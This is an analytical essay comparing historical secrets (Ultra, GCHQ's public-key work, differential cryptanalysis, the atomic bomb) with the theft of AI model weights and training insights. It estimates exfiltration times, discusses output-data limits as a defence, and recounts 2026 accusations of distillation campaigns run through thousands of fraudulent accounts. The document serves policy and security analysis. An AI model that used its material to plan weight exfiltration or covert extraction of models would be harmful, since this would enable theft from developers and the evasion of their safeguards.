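*Policing the Past* (Aldrich, 2004) describes how British officials wanted to hide Ultra forever but doubted that they could. On 31 July 1945 the government's main intelligence committee told the military chiefs that Ultra should "NEVER be disclosed". GCHQ wanted to protect its methods for use against future enemies, and feared that Germans would claim they had not been fairly beaten. But the committee expected historians to compare German and British records and see that the Allies had reacted too quickly to have relied on agents.

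Locking up the files would not have prevented this, so officials also shaped the published history. They told selected historians about Ultra and ordered them to leave it out of the official accounts. They screened memoirs. The head of the secret intelligence service had dinner with Churchill to persuade him to paraphrase the wartime telegrams in his memoirs, because the exact texts might have helped the Soviet Union decipher other messages sent on the same day.

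They also hid how MI5 had turned German agents and used them to feed Germany false information. In 1950 Duff Cooper, a former minister, published a novel based on one such deception, in which the British had planted false papers on a corpse. Officials then let Ewen Montagu, who had run the operation, publish an account of it, provided he presented it as an isolated stunt. The wider system stayed hidden until J. C. Masterman, who had chaired the committee in charge of it, published his memoir in 1972. The security services wanted to prosecute him, but the foreign secretary, who had been at Masterman's Oxford college, stopped them.

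F. W. Winterbotham's *The Ultra Secret* followed in 1974. According to Campbell's *An Update on the Interpretation of the Ultra Documentation*, Winterbotham had himself administered the oath of secrecy to wartime recruits, and his book took professional historians completely by surprise. It did so even though Gustave Bertrand, a French intelligence officer, had published a book about Enigma the year before. The journalist Malcolm Muggeridge had also disclosed the codebreaking in his 1973 memoirs, according to *The German Enigma Cipher Machine*, but few people had noticed either book.

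According to Aldrich, Britain kept Ultra secret after the war because governments in Africa and elsewhere still used Enigma and similar machines for diplomatic messages, which Britain and the United States were reading. The secrecy could not have done much against the Soviet Union, which had known about Ultra since the war. It did preserve an advantage over weak states, which had few means of testing their own ciphers. By the 1970s the machines were wearing out, and the secret was losing its value.

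### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to agree on a secret key beforehand. Armed forces needed enormous numbers of keys, which were hard to manage. James Ellis of GCHQ assumed, like everyone else, that there was no alternative. Then he read a wartime Bell Telephone Laboratories report about a scheme in which the listener adds noise to the telephone line and subtracts it afterwards, so that an eavesdropper hears only noise. The listener needs no secret in advance because he takes part in hiding the message. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis says it took him a few minutes in bed one night to prove that written messages could in theory be protected the same way.

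Ellis could not find a practical method. Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had been at GCHQ for about six weeks, found one overnight in 1973. The recipient picks two large prime numbers, P and Q, and announces only their product, N. The sender turns the message, a number M, into

C = M^N mod N

where "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. With the primes 3 and 5, N is 15. To send the number 2, the sender computes 2^15 = 32,768 and sends the remainder, 8. The recipient knows the primes and can reverse this by a short calculation. Anyone else must first find the primes from N, which is easy for 15 and hopeless for a product of hundreds of digits.

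Outsiders soon found the same ideas. The dates come from the list of papers in Ellis's history:

| Idea | GCHQ paper | First publication outside | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared key is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| A method using the product of two primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | under 3½ years |
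| A way to agree on a key over an open line | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months |

Malcolm Williamson had thought of his method well before he wrote it up, so his head start over Diffie and Hellman was longer than three months. NSA's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* confirms that they did not know about the British work.

GCHQ published Ellis's account in December 1997, so Cocks's method had stayed officially secret for 24 years. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks says GCHQ shared it with allied agencies but correctly judged it too demanding for the computers of the time. By December 1977, when officials were considering applications, the American version had been public for eight months. Britain therefore knew the method first but had not put it to use. Schneier (1998) argues in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*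 that GCHQ had the mathematics but did not see its significance. Cocks more or less agrees, saying that he did not foresee how much the public would need encryption.

### Differential cryptanalysis

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to protect messages between its cash machines and its computers. An IBM team designed a cipher with advice from the NSA, and in 1977 the US government adopted it as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The government published the entire cipher but not the reasons for its design. Don Coppersmith, a member of the team, gave those reasons 17 years later in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). He wrote that the team had known since 1974 of a powerful attack that the public literature did not describe.

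Cryptographers now call it differential cryptanalysis. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. In each round it mixes bits of the text with bits of the secret key and looks up the results in eight fixed tables. The mixing operation, written ⊕, gives 0 if two bits are the same and 1 if they differ. Suppose an attacker has two messages encrypted with the same key, and they have the bits *a* and *b* in the same place. The key bit *k* drops out when he compares them:

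(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

The attacker then knows how the two inputs to a table differ, but not the inputs themselves. The tables are slightly uneven, so a given input difference makes some output differences more likely than others. In Coppersmith's example, one output difference arises from 8 of the 32 possible input pairs, when an even spread would give 2. By following the most likely differences through the rounds for a very large number of message pairs, he can work out the key.

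IBM's designers chose tables in which no output difference is more common than in that example, and arranged the cipher so that any pattern has to pass through many tables. After talks with the NSA, they kept these rules secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack. It worked against many ciphers, and revealing it would have weakened the American advantage over other countries.

Differential cryptanalysis stayed out of public research for about 16 years. Bert den Boer used some of its ideas in 1988 against a Japanese cipher, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, Biham and Shamir showed that it could break versions of DES with up to 15 of the cipher's 16 rounds faster than trying every key. Their later attack on the full cipher was impractical because it needed more than 100 trillion messages chosen by the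 attacker.

Secrecy also led many people to suspect that the NSA had hidden a weakness in DES. Coppersmith acknowledged that he had an interest in denying this, but the public research supports him, since DES resisted the attack far better than a cipher with randomly chosen tables would have. Nobody has published what the NSA did with the technique in those years, so its value to the United States is unknown.

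### What the cases had in common

The Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Germany and Japan until the day the bomb was used, but it failed to keep its secrets from the Soviet Union. The British had interned leading German physicists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. When the physicists heard about Hiroshima, Werner Heisenberg at first refused to believe that the bomb was atomic.

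| | Ultra | Public-key cryptography | Differential cryptanalysis | Atomic bomb, against Germany and Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed secret | from Germany until 1945, from the public until 1974 | 1970 to 1997 | 1974 to about 1990 | 1942 to August 1945 |
| People involved | about 12,000 at Bletchley Park | a few at GCHQ, plus allied agencies | at least ten at IBM, plus NSA staff | over 100,000 |
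| Did use reveal it? | in part | GCHQ did not use it | in part | completely |
| Idea or industry | industry | idea | idea | industry |
| How hard rivals looked | several inquiries, which reached the wrong answer | not known | many researchers studied DES | little |
| Outside researchers on the same problem | few | yes, by the mid-1970s | yes, from 1977 | a few, in small programmes |

The number of people involved ranges from about a dozen to more than 100,000, so it explains little here. It matters more whether using a secret reveals it. Britain's wartime sabotage organisation, the Special Operations Executive, worked under the same government and secrecy laws as Bletchley Park, but it relied on foreign resistance groups and on recruits whose backgrounds nobody had checked. Aldrich calls its kind of work "noisy". Its existence was public by the spring of 1945, and memoirs soon followed. Bletchley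 Park's staff worked indoors in Britain, and the Germans could usually explain what they saw without concluding that their ciphers had been broken.

The Germans' confidence in Enigma did as much as British discretion to keep the codebreaking secret. Their experts kept looking for spies because they believed nobody could break the machine. Heisenberg similarly doubted that the Americans could have built an atomic bomb when he had not.

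Outside researchers could end a secret's advantage without any leak by developing the same technology themselves. This happened with public-key cryptography and with Colossus, the electronic computer that Bletchley Park used against Tunny. The BBC's *Unseen images of code breaking computer that helped win WW2* says Colossus's existence stayed largely secret until the early 2000s, though the computer scientist Brian Randell recalls in *Ultra revelations* that he described it in some detail at a conference in 1976. By either date, the secret had long ceased to matter for computing, because American engineers had publicly demonstrated their own electronic computer, ENIAC, in 1946.

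Ideas are especially easy to rediscover, since a few clever people can find them without special equipment. Ultra, however, depended on hundreds of machines and a constant supply of intercepted messages, which only a few governments could have assembled.

### Cases that break the pattern

In the late 1940s American codebreakers were reading messages of the Soviet armed forces, police and industry. In 1948 the Soviets changed all of these ciphers within a few months. *The Korean War* (2005), a reposted NSA history, attributes the loss to William Weisband, a KGB recruit who worked among the codebreakers. According to CrimeReads, it was by some estimates the worst intelligence loss in American history. Kim Philby, whom CrimeReads also suspects, became the British liaison officer in Washington only in 1949, after the ciphers had changed.

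The American codebreaking of Soviet messages was much like Ultra. A large organisation did work that outsiders could hardly see or repeat, and the Soviets had not worked out for themselves that their ciphers were weak. The codebreaking failed because Weisband told the Soviets about it. If Cairncross had spied for Germany, Ultra would probably have ended just as quickly. Bletchley Park avoided this partly by luck and partly because MI5 controlled the German agents in Britain.

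Magic, the American reading of Japanese diplomatic ciphers, was the same kind of secret as Ultra, but it came out in 1946 because the United States held a public inquiry into the attack on Pearl Harbor. British officials were dismayed, since they expected someone to ask about German ciphers next. The only important difference between the two secrets was that the American government, unlike the British, had a political reason to disclose its own.

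Differential cryptanalysis counts against the claim that others soon discover the same ideas. Researchers had the complete design of DES from 1977, and some of them suspected a trick, yet they took about 13 years to find the attack. Diffie and Hellman had almost no clues, but they reached Ellis's idea in half that time. No feature in the table explains the difference. Motive doesn't explain it either, because cryptographers had a stronger reason to study DES than to look for something that everyone thought impossible.

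Large industrial projects can also stay secret from the public for years, as the F-117 did until 1988. But debris from the first hydrogen bomb test may have revealed the idea behind the weapon.

### Secrets nobody can count

The table also relies on the public record, which may make outsiders look quicker at catching up than they are. Adding more cases of the same kind would not fix this. Ellis explains that cryptographers' employers normally reveal a secret only once they are sure that keeping it has no further benefit. Rediscovery by outsiders is one of the most common reasons the benefit ends. GCHQ could publish its papers in 1997 because their ideas were already in use all over the world. If one of its mathematicians had found something equally important in 1973 that nobody outside has found since, GCHQ would have good reason to keep it secret.

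After Coppersmith published his account, Adi Shamir challenged him to say that he knew of no stronger attack on DES. Bruce Schneier's textbook, *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, records that Coppersmith chose not to answer. His silence doesn't show whether he knew of one, because a careful keeper of secrets would say nothing in either case.

Undetected spying distorts the record in the other direction, because a stolen secret can look as if it was kept. Between 1974 and 1990, the public evidence would have supported a historian who wrote that Ultra had never reached the Soviet Union, although it had. Geoffrey Prime, a linguist at GCHQ in the 1970s, was a Soviet spy, and a British court convicted him in 1982. Nobody has shown that he knew about the encryption papers, and only Russian files could settle whether anyone else passed them on.

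The sample is also narrow, since three of the four cases in the table concern codes and come from two agencies that worked closely together. Codes are unusual because a government that learns someone is reading its messages can change its codes within months, so both sides work hard to hide what they can read. A government that learns how a rival builds submarines has no comparable chance to undo the rival's advantage.

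## How small AI secrets are

Some AI secrets, like Clifford Cocks's encryption method, are ideas that would fit on a page. Model weights have no close parallel in the earlier cases, because they are both a finished product and a computer file. They take up far more space than the ideas, so thieves have to steal them in different ways, and the owner has a different chance of noticing.

### The size of a model

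Engineers call the individual numbers in a weight file parameters, and the size of the file is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. Companies rarely publish the size of their leading closed models, but one trillion parameters is a reasonable round figure. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025 as an open-weight model, has about that many. At one byte each:

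file size = 10^12 parameters × 1 byte = 10^12 bytes = 1 terabyte

A byte is eight bits, and a one-gigabit line, which many households can now buy, carries a billion bits per second:

time = (8 × 10^12 bits) ÷ (10^9 bits per second) = 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 13 minutes

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is a 2-terabyte file that takes about 4 hours 27 minutes to transfer at one gigabit per second. Engineers often round parameters to one byte because the smaller model is cheaper to run and loses little accuracy. At one byte each, even a model with ten trillion parameters would take less than a day.

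The same calculation gives transfer times for the earlier thefts. The bomb figure assumes that each of the 10,000 pages from the Manhattan Project held about 2,500 characters, at one byte per character.

| What the thieves took, or could take | Size | Time over a one-gigabit line | Source of the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project papers, as plain text | 25 megabytes | 0.2 seconds | arithmetic from historians' page count |
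| F-22 files | 220 megabytes | 2 seconds | The Register |
| C-17 files | 65 gigabytes | 9 minutes | the hackers' claim, in The Register |
| Weights, one byte per parameter | 1 terabyte | 2 hours 13 minutes | arithmetic |
| Weights, two bytes per parameter | 2 terabytes | 4 hours 27 minutes | arithmetic |
| All the thefts in the leaked NSA slides | 50 terabytes | 4 days 15 hours | NSA |

The one-terabyte model is 15 times as large as the C-17 files and about 40,000 times as large as the bomb papers, although scans of the drawings would narrow the latter gap. But the thefts in the NSA slides totaled 50 times the size of the model. If the slides are right, a terabyte is well within what a state's hackers can take.

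Volume is a poor guide to value, though. Nextgov's *Chinese man accused of nicking data on C-17 U.S. military cargo plane* (2014) noted that there was no evidence of classified information in the 65 gigabytes, and a Chinese factory with all of it would still have had to build the aircraft. A weight file, by contrast, is the working product. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, compared its theft in his 2024 essay Situational Awareness to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. The comparison overstates the danger because a thief needs suitable computers to run the model, but it also understates it because a thief can copy the file any number of times, while a bomb explodes only once.

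A thief who wants to stay unnoticed may move data much more slowly than the connection allows. According to Security Affairs' *chinese hacker sentenced*, the attacks on Boeing probably took place between 14 January and 20 March 2010. If the hackers took the C-17 files evenly over those 65 days, they moved one gigabyte a day, and stealing a one-terabyte model at that pace would take nearly three years. This comparison is rough because the hackers may have taken most of the files in a few nights, and The Washington Times (2016) dates the theft to 2009.

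### Ideas that fit in a sentence

Algorithmic insights can be far smaller than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, in their RAND study, divide them into three categories:

- Pretraining and training-time insights change what developers train or how they train it. One example is the transformer, the design behind most current language models.
- Post-training insights improve a model after its main training, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people compare a model's answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely.
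- Inference and deployment insights make a finished model cheaper to run or get better answers out of it. Rounding the weights is one, and prompting a model to reason step by step is another.

Some AI secrets, such as a new way of wording prompts, can be explained in a few sentences. Others, such as a complete training system, are tens of thousands of lines of code. At 40 characters a line, 50,000 lines take up 2 megabytes, which is 1/500,000 the size of a one-terabyte model. The difference in size between the sentences and the code would hardly matter to a hacker, but an employee can memorise only the sentences.

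An insight can take far more work to find than to pass on. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 language models to learn how best to use a fixed amount of computing. They concluded that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text, and that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Anyone told this conclusion in advance could have skipped training most of the 400 models.

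The RAND study lists six characteristics that organisations can use to decide which insights to protect. The first four affect how hard an insight is to guard, and the last two affect how much a rival would want it.

| Characteristic | What it covers | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Size | how much information the insight contains | a few sentences to a whole software system |
| Access | how many staff need it for their work | a small research team to engineers across the company |
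| Medium | where it exists | code, documents, slides, people's memories |
| Observability | whether outsiders can detect it from the product | a training trick that leaves no trace, or the idea of a model that reasons before answering |
| Transferability | whether it works on other models, computers and tasks | a niche technique to one that helps almost any model |
| Shelf life | how long it stays valuable | weeks to years |

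An insight can stop being a useful secret because something better replaces it or because someone else finds it, as others did with GCHQ's encryption methods. Bletchley Park's codebreaking differed from the atomic bomb in how easily rivals could observe it. The same insight can also be stored in several places. A training recipe may be in a code repository, an internal report and its inventors' heads, so locking up the repository protects only one copy.

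Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism at the heart of the transformer, which experts at their workshop thought could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The central formula is indeed one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) V

For each word in a passage, the model calculates three lists of numbers, called a query (Q), a key (K) and a value (V). It multiplies each query by every key to score how relevant the other words are, and divides the scores by the square root of d, the length of the key, to keep them from growing too large. Softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one, which the model uses to average the values. Google researchers published this method in 2017, so nobody had to steal it.

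The finding rests on the judgement of 20 experts. The transformer shows that a very valuable insight can be small, but one example can't show that size and value are unrelated in general. The example is also biased, because outsiders know about the transformer through its inventors' publication, while a training system that takes long to describe and gives a company its advantage may never become public. Elsewhere the study makes the stronger claim that some of the properties that make insights valuable also make them hard to secure. If that holds generally, the most valuable insights would be harder to defend than the rest.

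Like the laser builders Harry Collins studied, someone who overheard the attention formula at a party would still have had to work out a good deal, including how to train a large model with it. But experienced researchers could do much of this by experiment, and they would already know which idea was worth the effort.

### One model or every later model

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model at once and adapt it to new tasks without doing any research. But the model stays about as good as it was when it was stolen, so a thief who relies on it has the same problem as the Soviet engineers who copied IBM's computers and were always at least one design behind. A stolen insight gives the thief nothing to run, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rival who had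 learned the method before its publication could have made all its later language models much more useful. For this reason they consider some insights, in certain respects, more valuable than any single model.

The study gives growth rates that allow a rough estimate of how much time an insight could save. Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. An insight that divides the computing needed by k is therefore equal to

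8 × log₂ k months

of average progress in techniques. An insight that halves the computing is worth eight months, and one that cuts it to a tenth is worth about 27 months.

These figures assume that the rival would otherwise have improved only through better techniques. Developers also buy more computers, and the study estimates that computing for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. With the roughly threefold yearly gain from techniques, the total is about fifteenfold. A rival that kept up with both rates would make up a factor of two in about three months and a factor of ten in about ten months. Stealing an insight worth a factor of two could thus save eight months or three, depending on how fast the rival's supply of computers is growing. It would save less if the rival was about to discover the idea anyway, and nothing if the rival lacked the computers, data and engineers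 to use it, though the rival could still sell it to someone better equipped.

Situational Awareness gives a higher estimate of the value of insights. In it, Aschenbrenner estimated that stealing the leading American laboratories' techniques would be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten times larger, or more. He thought that American limits on chip exports perhaps tripled China's computing costs, which would make the techniques matter more than the limits. But he was arguing for much tighter security, and he projected his figure from past trends, assuming that American laboratories would be years ahead by default.

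The same essay suggests that the distinction between weights and insights may not last. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought stealing GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's best models, would do little for China without knowledge of how it was made. He was far more worried about the theft of a model that could do AI research itself, because the thief could use it to find new insights. Even an ordinary weight file reveals some of the techniques used to make the model, as the RAND study notes, so stealing weights can also mean stealing some insights.

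### How size helps the owner

The size of weights gives their owner something to watch. A company can keep them on a few servers, and it can measure how much data leaves the building. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains the principle behind such limits: if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. The minimum time for a theft is then

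days = file size ÷ data allowed out per day

With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, stealing the one-terabyte model would take at least 100 days, even if the thief used the whole allowance and left none for the company's customers.

Any limit on outgoing data must leave room for customers' text, however, and a busy service sends out a lot of it. If a million people each receive 10,000 words a day, at six bytes a word, the service sends 60 gigabytes a day. A thief who could disguise weights as all of that traffic would need only 17 days to steal them. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes compressing the outgoing text, because text compresses very well and weights generally do not. If the company compressed its text tenfold, it could cut the limit to 6 gigabytes a day, and the theft would take 167 days. The paper also suggests a stricter arrangement, in which the most capable models send only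 short answers to a weaker model, which writes the full text for the customer.

Limits like these slow a theft, which helps only if someone notices and stops it. In the aircraft thefts, hackers took a large volume of files from American contractors' networks before anyone stopped them. The limits must also cover what people carry out, since a drive that holds a terabyte fits in a pocket.

Limiting outgoing data would not stop an idea from leaking. Ten minutes of conversation, at 150 words a minute, contains about 9 kilobytes, so a limit of 10 gigabytes a day would let through more than a million such conversations. An employee can also remember the idea, as Klaus Fuchs did when he wrote out equations for his courier. Reading out the weights at one number per second, by contrast, would take more than 31,000 years. The RAND study lists 44 ways an adversary could obtain insights, and six apply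 especially to insights because people can communicate them to each other. These six include questioning staff in casual conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Companies can reduce the number of places where an insight exists, but the researchers doubt that any company could isolate its insights completely, so the study's security levels depend heavily on compartmentalisation.

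Small secrets can still last. The idea behind differential cryptanalysis takes a few lines to explain, and IBM and the NSA kept it out of public research for about 16 years. Several people at trading firms that rely on mathematical models told Aschenbrenner that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage, yet these firms keep their secrets. His evidence is hearsay, and the firms' competitors are mostly other companies, which have fewer ways to spy than a state does. Still, the example shows that the owner's habits and the rival's effort matter as well as the size of the secret.

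The owner is also less likely to notice the loss of an idea than the loss of files. Copying a terabyte across a network can leave records for investigators to read, as the hackers' file lists did in the Boeing thefts. Someone who changes jobs and remembers a formula leaves no such record, and if the formula later turns up in a rival's model, the rival may have discovered it independently.

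## How quickly AI secrets can be copied and used

A thief who takes an AI model's weights needs only computers with enough memory to hold them, electricity, software to run the model and a few engineers to set it up. By contrast, the Soviet Union needed reactors, chemical plants and hundreds of thousands of workers to make use of the plans for the plutonium bomb. A rival may not even need the weights, because it can ask a model millions of questions and train its own on the answers. In 2026, American companies and agencies repeatedly accused Chinese developers of doing this.

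### Running a stolen model

The chips that run large AI models keep the weights in their own fast memory. The H200, a leading chip of 2024 from the American company Nvidia, holds 141 gigabytes, so for a one-terabyte model a thief needs at least

1,000 gigabytes ÷ 141 gigabytes per chip = 7.1, rounded up to 8 chips

Eight chips fit in one server, but the thief would probably want 16, because the model also needs memory for the text it is working on. Two such servers draw about 20 kilowatts, as much as ten electric kettles. Export controls can hardly stop a state from getting 16 chips.

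Using the model on a large scale takes many more. Suppose 16 chips together produce 10,000 tokens a second (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). A state that wanted 100,000 copies working at once, each writing 50 tokens a second, would need

100,000 × 50 ÷ 10,000 × 16 = 8,000 chips

The speed is an assumption, and the true figure could be several times higher or lower. Even so, a government could use a stolen model to look for weaknesses in a rival's computer networks with one rack of equipment, but it would need a large data centre to staff a research programme with the model.

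Software is a smaller obstacle, because programmers have written free programs for running open-weight models. The thief may also need the owner's code, since the weights alone do not fully specify the calculation, but can work out much of the design from the names and sizes of the tables in the file. Gilli and Gilli argue that a modern fighter's complexity protects it from being copied, but a thief who has a model's weight file does not have to recreate the complexity it contains.

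| What the thief has | What the thief still needs | Time until use |
|---|---|---|
| Plans of the plutonium bomb | uranium, reactors, chemical plants, a huge workforce | about 4 years (Soviet Union) |
| Files on stealth fighters | factories, engines, coatings, flight tests, new software | 15 years or more, if China's J-35 drew on them |
| Model weights | 8 or more chips, power, serving software, a few engineers | days or weeks |
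| A training method | data, thousands of chips, experienced researchers | months |

The times for AI are estimates. The best evidence on how quickly stolen weights could be used comes from a leak. In February 2023 the American company Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers. Someone posted them online in early March, and about a week later a programmer released software that ran the smallest version on a laptop. Meta had published the design, though, and the models were much smaller than today's leading ones, so a thief would probably need longer to use a leading model with a secret design.

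### Using a stolen training method

A thief who has only the method must still train a model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours. It assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2.788 million × $2 = about $5.6 million

That run used 2,048 chips for about eight weeks. The figure leaves out the earlier research and failed experiments, which a stolen method would let a rival skip. It also leaves out most of the data collection.

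The computing needed to use a stolen method depends on which stage of training it improves. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, as saying that pretraining takes very large runs, while post-training depends more on good examples. A rival with few chips would therefore gain more from a stolen post-training technique than from a pretraining one.

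People disagree about whether a thief of AI secrets also needs the owner's tacit knowledge. Those who think it matters little point out that stolen code runs for a thief just as it did for its owner. The laser builders Harry Collins studied failed because nobody had written down how short a certain wire had to be. The comparable details of a training program are written in a settings file, because the program would not run without them. The thief also doesn't have to spend six years training workers, as a shipyard does with welders.

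The opposing argument is that copied code can be hard to use. During a long training run, chips fail and the model's errors can suddenly shoot up, and engineers must decide whether to carry on or return to a saved copy. Code written for one kind of chip may run badly on another. DeepSeek has been adapting its software from Nvidia's chips to those made by the Chinese company Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Code also contains the choices that worked but not the reasons for them, and it gives little help in choosing the next experiment, a judgement researchers call "research taste".

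Much of this disagreement is about what the thief wants to do. Code helps a great deal in repeating a known result on similar equipment, but inventing the next method takes judgement. The rival's own experience matters just as much. Chinese laboratories already have people who can train large models, and *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that by July 2026 prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models. Tacit knowledge is a weak barrier against these laboratories, though it would be a much stronger one against a state whose engineers had never trained a large model.

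### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student reads the teacher's answer and predicts each token in turn. Its error on a token is

error = −ln *q*

where *q* is the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote. If *q* is 0.1 the error is 2.3, and if *q* is 0.5 it is 0.7. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average error, so the student comes to answer similar questions much as the teacher would.

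The teacher's answers are valuable because they are cleaner than most text on the web and can show the reasoning step by step. A former engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba told Reuters, in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, that one expensive query also produces an example the developer can use repeatedly. In November 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported that they had selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters.

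A teacher model can also grade a student model's answers. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. Such grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

Limits on outgoing data could slow the theft of model weights but do little against distillation. At 1,000 words an answer and six bytes a word, 16 million answers total only 96 gigabytes, and the developer sends them out as ordinary replies to customers.

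A distilled model usually remains weaker than the original. Reuters reports that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing. It also cannot transfer skills that don't appear in the original model's outputs. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on distillation too heavily could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

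### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies used resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed the traffic with that of ordinary customers. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through network addresses, payment methods and data attached to the requests. It said some of that data matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models.

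A second report, in September, gave much larger numbers, which Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) sets out:

| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | named |
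| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu (also called Z.AI) | not named | over 3.4 million, June and July |

Tom's Hardware reported that in June Anthropic had told senators about only 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba, through about 25,000 accounts. The periods overlap, so either the traffic surged in July or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. Anthropic also claimed that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded their own customers' questions to Claude. The sensitive ones included a question about a person tracked across hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, from a user Anthropic thought likely to belong to the Chinese military, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*.

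The US government made its own accusation in April, in a memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* quotes his reference to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". He said the campaigns produced models that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reported that he also said the copies lacked the full capabilities of the originals.

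The most detailed official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published on 8 September by the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. The agencies accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They said this had significantly shortened development times but did not say by how much.

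Parts of the agencies' account are hard to reconcile with release dates. They list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, its first reasoning model. R1 came out on 20 January 2025, before most of the listed models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7. The newer models may have contributed to the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released later, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in late September 2025, after the period the agencies give. The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI had published its weights for anyone to use.

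China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. It described distillation as a neutral and common technique and said American companies had themselves disclosed distilling many Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reported that a foreign ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to self-reliance. Neither ministry addressed the specific claims about accounts and traffic in its published statement.

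Nobody outside the companies and agencies can check those claims either. Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses, and it said its findings supported the chip export controls it campaigns for. But its evidence is more specific than the agencies', and OpenAI separately linked an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning to people associated with Moonshot.

Whether this counts as theft depends on the act. Opening thousands of accounts under false identities is deception and breaks the terms of service. Training a model on another model's answers, known as distillation, is closer to reverse engineering a product that is on sale. Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competitors. American companies have also done it to each other. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies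 of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in July that covert distillation on an industrial scale could amount to theft and lead to sanctions. Zhou (2026) wrote in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist over distillation.

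### How much distillation contributes

The three agencies called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale of a campaign is weak evidence of how much it helped, since the Shanghai researchers needed only about 5,000 answers, and a company could collect millions and gain little. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people who knew how Chinese developers work said it was one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Moonshot has denied that the improvements in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation and credits changes to the model's design.

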